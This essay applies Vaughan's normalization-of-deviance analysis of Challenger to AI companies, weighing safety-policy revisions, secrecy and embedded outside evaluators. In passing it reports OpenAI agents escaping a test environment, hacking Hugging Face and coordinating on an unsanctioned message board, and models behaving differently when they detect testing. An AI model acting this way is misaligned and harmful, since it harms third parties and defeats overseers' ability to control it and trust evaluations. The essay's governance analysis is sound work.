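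In the last paragraph of her book, Vaughan had also predicted another accident, arguing that NASA was reproducing the causes of the first. The prediction came true, but anyone who accepted Feynman's estimate that about 1 flight in 100 would end in disaster could have made it without a theory of organizations. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights after Challenger was about 59 percent.

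### How the causes fit together

Vaughan argues that neither the normalization of deviance, the culture of production nor structural secrecy explains the disaster alone. By 1985, normalization had led everyone who assessed the boosters to start from the judgement that some erosion was an acceptable risk. The culture of production discouraged people from reopening that judgement, because doing so would have meant stopping flights for tests. Structural secrecy kept others from challenging the judgement, because their only evidence came from the engineers who had made it.

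When senior administrators cleared a flight, the work group could take the approval as confirmation of its assessment, even though the administrators had relied on what the work group told them.

The missing temperature data are an example of this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that engineers realized in 1985 that they needed to know how cold affected the seals, but put the work off because they had already classed the damage as acceptable. Time and money were going to problems that NASA ranked as more urgent, so the engineers were under little pressure to begin. Reviewers who saw only the work group's charts were unlikely to notice that the data were missing, and they were still missing on the eve of the launch.

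## Whether the explanation fits companies competing to build AI

NASA was a government monopoly, and its schedule pressure came from its bargain with Congress and the White House. The companies building advanced AI have rivals that may release a better model next month, so an explanation built on NASA may not apply to them.

Vaughan's later work narrows this gap. In *System Effects*, she argues that every organization competes for resources, such as equipment, skilled staff and customers, and for standing among its peers. Some organizations want to move up and others only want to keep their place, but any of them can run short of resources, however large or rich. On this view, NASA's dependence on Congress was a form of competition. Vaughan had also first studied structural secrecy in a private company, the drugstore chain that double-billed Medicaid.

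Vaughan's article does not discuss AI companies, but others have applied her argument to them. The argument is broad enough to include them, but if every organization competes, competition cannot explain why only some have disasters. Air traffic control stayed mostly safe despite scarce money and tight deadlines, so showing that AI companies are under pressure is not enough to show that her explanation fits them.

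### The case for the parallel

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the leading AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which they believe is the first sustained attempt to do so. They take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from prior success, and the erosion of independent oversight. False assurance means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Oversight erodes when regulators gradually come to collaborate with the industry they regulate.

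They trace these mechanisms through three disasters. One is Challenger, which illustrates production pressure and false assurance. Another is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which illustrates structural secrecy. Operators there had been handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them, so what they knew never reached the people who could have acted on it.

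The third case, the Boeing 737 MAX, is the most relevant to AI because Boeing was responding to a competitor. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, and managers at the regulator had overruled their own engineers.

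The Boeing case shows that commercial rivalry can contribute to a disaster, but it is less clear that rivalry did so in the way Vaughan describes. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks but the company's culture overrode the engineers. By Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers had come to believe that the risk was acceptable. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that their three cases cannot show how often these mechanisms lead to disaster, since all three ended in one.

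Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate in AI companies. Competition between a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, encourages the companies to treat safety work as an obstacle, because an evaluation might delay a release. They claim that the burden of proof has reversed, as it did at NASA, so people urging caution have to prove their case. This may be true, but three of the four works they cite for it date from 2018 or earlier, so those works cannot show how companies make decisions today.

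The culture of production also includes more than production pressure. The booster engineers did not see safety work as an obstacle, and completing it reassured them. To find the same culture in an AI company, a researcher would have to show that people who care about safety have come to see the release schedule as part of sound technical judgement.

On structural secrecy, the paper argues that safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, so a safety researcher's concern may never influence a release. Its main evidence is the public explanations of researchers who have left. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Such accounts are valuable because outsiders have few others. But Leike was an executive complaining about the company's priorities. If leaders hear a warning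 and overrule it, the problem is power rather than structural secrecy. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

The evidence on oversight is better. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement would probably have gone unnoticed without an outside reviewer, though one case does not show that companies usually judge themselves too favorably.

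### Learning or normalizing?

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence that AI companies are normalizing risk. One would expect staff departures, evaluations that companies run themselves, and revised safety policies if they were, but also if they were learning under difficult conditions. In the case Vaughan studied, the full record became available only after the disaster.

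They therefore propose a partial test. A researcher would collect each version of a company's safety policy, record whether each change made it stricter or looser, and compare the dates with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched.

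A change Anthropic made in February 2026 shows how this would work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 narrowed that commitment. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

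Much of the evidence points to competition. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

There is also evidence of learning. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, which is a good reason to rewrite them. The new version also added a public roadmap of safety goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, notes that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A researcher would need to compare the new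 version with the old text, not with the firmer promise many people thought Anthropic had made.

On balance, this revision looks more like a response to competition than to new safety information, at least on pausing. But one revision cannot settle the question. AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will follow a rival's release, and this one also came during Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of its models. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after version 3.0. A fair test would classify all of these changes, and those in other companies' policies, as responses to competition or to safety information, and then look for a pattern. Preferably, the people classifying them would not know what else was happening at the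 time.

Even then, the test may separate learning from competition, but it cannot separate people who no longer see a risk from people who see it and go ahead because their rivals will. That distinction is central to Vaughan's work. Kaplan's public reason was that stopping alone would not help anyone, and he did not suggest that the danger had come to seem normal. His reason was a deliberate calculation, though not necessarily an amoral one.

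Competition can also make a policy stricter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A House of Commons committee letter (2026) describes how the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. In September, after details of the attack had emerged and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. His pledge followed both a safety incident and a competitor's move, so it could count either way under the test.

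Another possible counterexample is Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, which an MP asked about in a written question (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister's answer did not discuss the reasons for the pause. If a safety finding prompted it, the pause would count as learning, at some commercial cost.

### Where AI differs from the shuttle

Normalization of deviance requires a baseline to deviate from. The booster's designers expected no erosion, so the first damaged O-ring clearly departed from the design. AI developers train their models instead of specifying each part, and often have no such baseline. Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly or just how the model works. They think this makes drift more likely, because whatever companies usually do becomes the standard. That is plausible, but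 without a baseline almost any change could count as drift, which makes the claim hard to refute. A company's published thresholds help, because outsiders can hold the company to them.

AI's faults are also harder to inspect. Thiokol could take a recovered booster apart and measure the rings. A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than an undamaged ring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group has demonstrated this change in behavior in joint work with OpenAI.

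AI companies compare well with NASA in another respect. They employ large safety teams, publish research on how their models might go wrong, and in some cases warn the public about their own products. NASA did not tell Challenger's crew about the problem with the rings. Barkett and colleagues accept that this difference is real, but argue that awareness will not prevent normalization while the structures that cause it remain. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The shuttle program gives their argument some support, since the work group reported erosion openly in its launch reviews and NASA kept flying.

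The paper also treats companies and governments as largely alike, and lists this among its weaknesses. A state AI programme that depends on politicians for its funding might resemble NASA more than a company does.

### Secrecy towards rivals

AI companies keep many secrets on purpose, whereas structural secrecy is unintentional. The two are easy to confuse because both leave overseers short of information.

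METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains an example of deliberate secrecy. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was doing more of the research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

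A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

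Byrne's request would be a sensible remedy for commercial secrecy, because the company knows what it is withholding and could show it to someone it trusts. It would do little about structural secrecy, because a confidential copy of a briefing doesn't help if the doubts were lost before anyone wrote it, as happened when NASA's managers discussed the damage to Columbia. To find structural secrecy in an AI company, an investigator would have to compare what its researchers thought with what its leaders heard. Barkett and colleagues had no internal records to make that comparison.

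Commercial secrecy can still make reviewers depend on other people for information, as Vaughan found at NASA. The committee has to rely on METR's judgement much as NASA's senior administrators relied on the booster engineers'. The committee does know that evidence is missing, whereas NASA's reviewers often could not tell what a presenter had left out.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

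Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies could reduce both kinds of secrecy. Vaughan's account of why NASA's safety bodies failed suggests judging such evaluators by whether they have independent information, independent funding and enough authority to make the company act.

The main argument for moving evaluators inside the companies is that they would have more information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the finished model are in a similar position to the Flight Readiness reviewers who saw only the engineers' charts.

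Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in this respect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The effort is still small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks for its November assessment and held about fifteen interviews.

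OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access in its six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

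The limits on conversation matter most for structural secrecy, because at NASA the doubts that disappeared had often been voiced only in conversation. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

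Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's September pledge. That assessment seems right, although Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

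The evaluators depend less on the companies they evaluate for money than NASA's safety offices depended on NASA. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI except computing costs and equipment. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Financial independence does not remove every conflict of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them, as METR itself disclosed. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges is right that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

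The reviewers' weakest point is their authority. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and its published terms give it no power to delay a release. By contrast, the independent technical authority that the Columbia board proposed for NASA would have made the final decisions on technical matters.

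Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Companies have already turned away some outside testers. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation. They point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the airlines' regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full.
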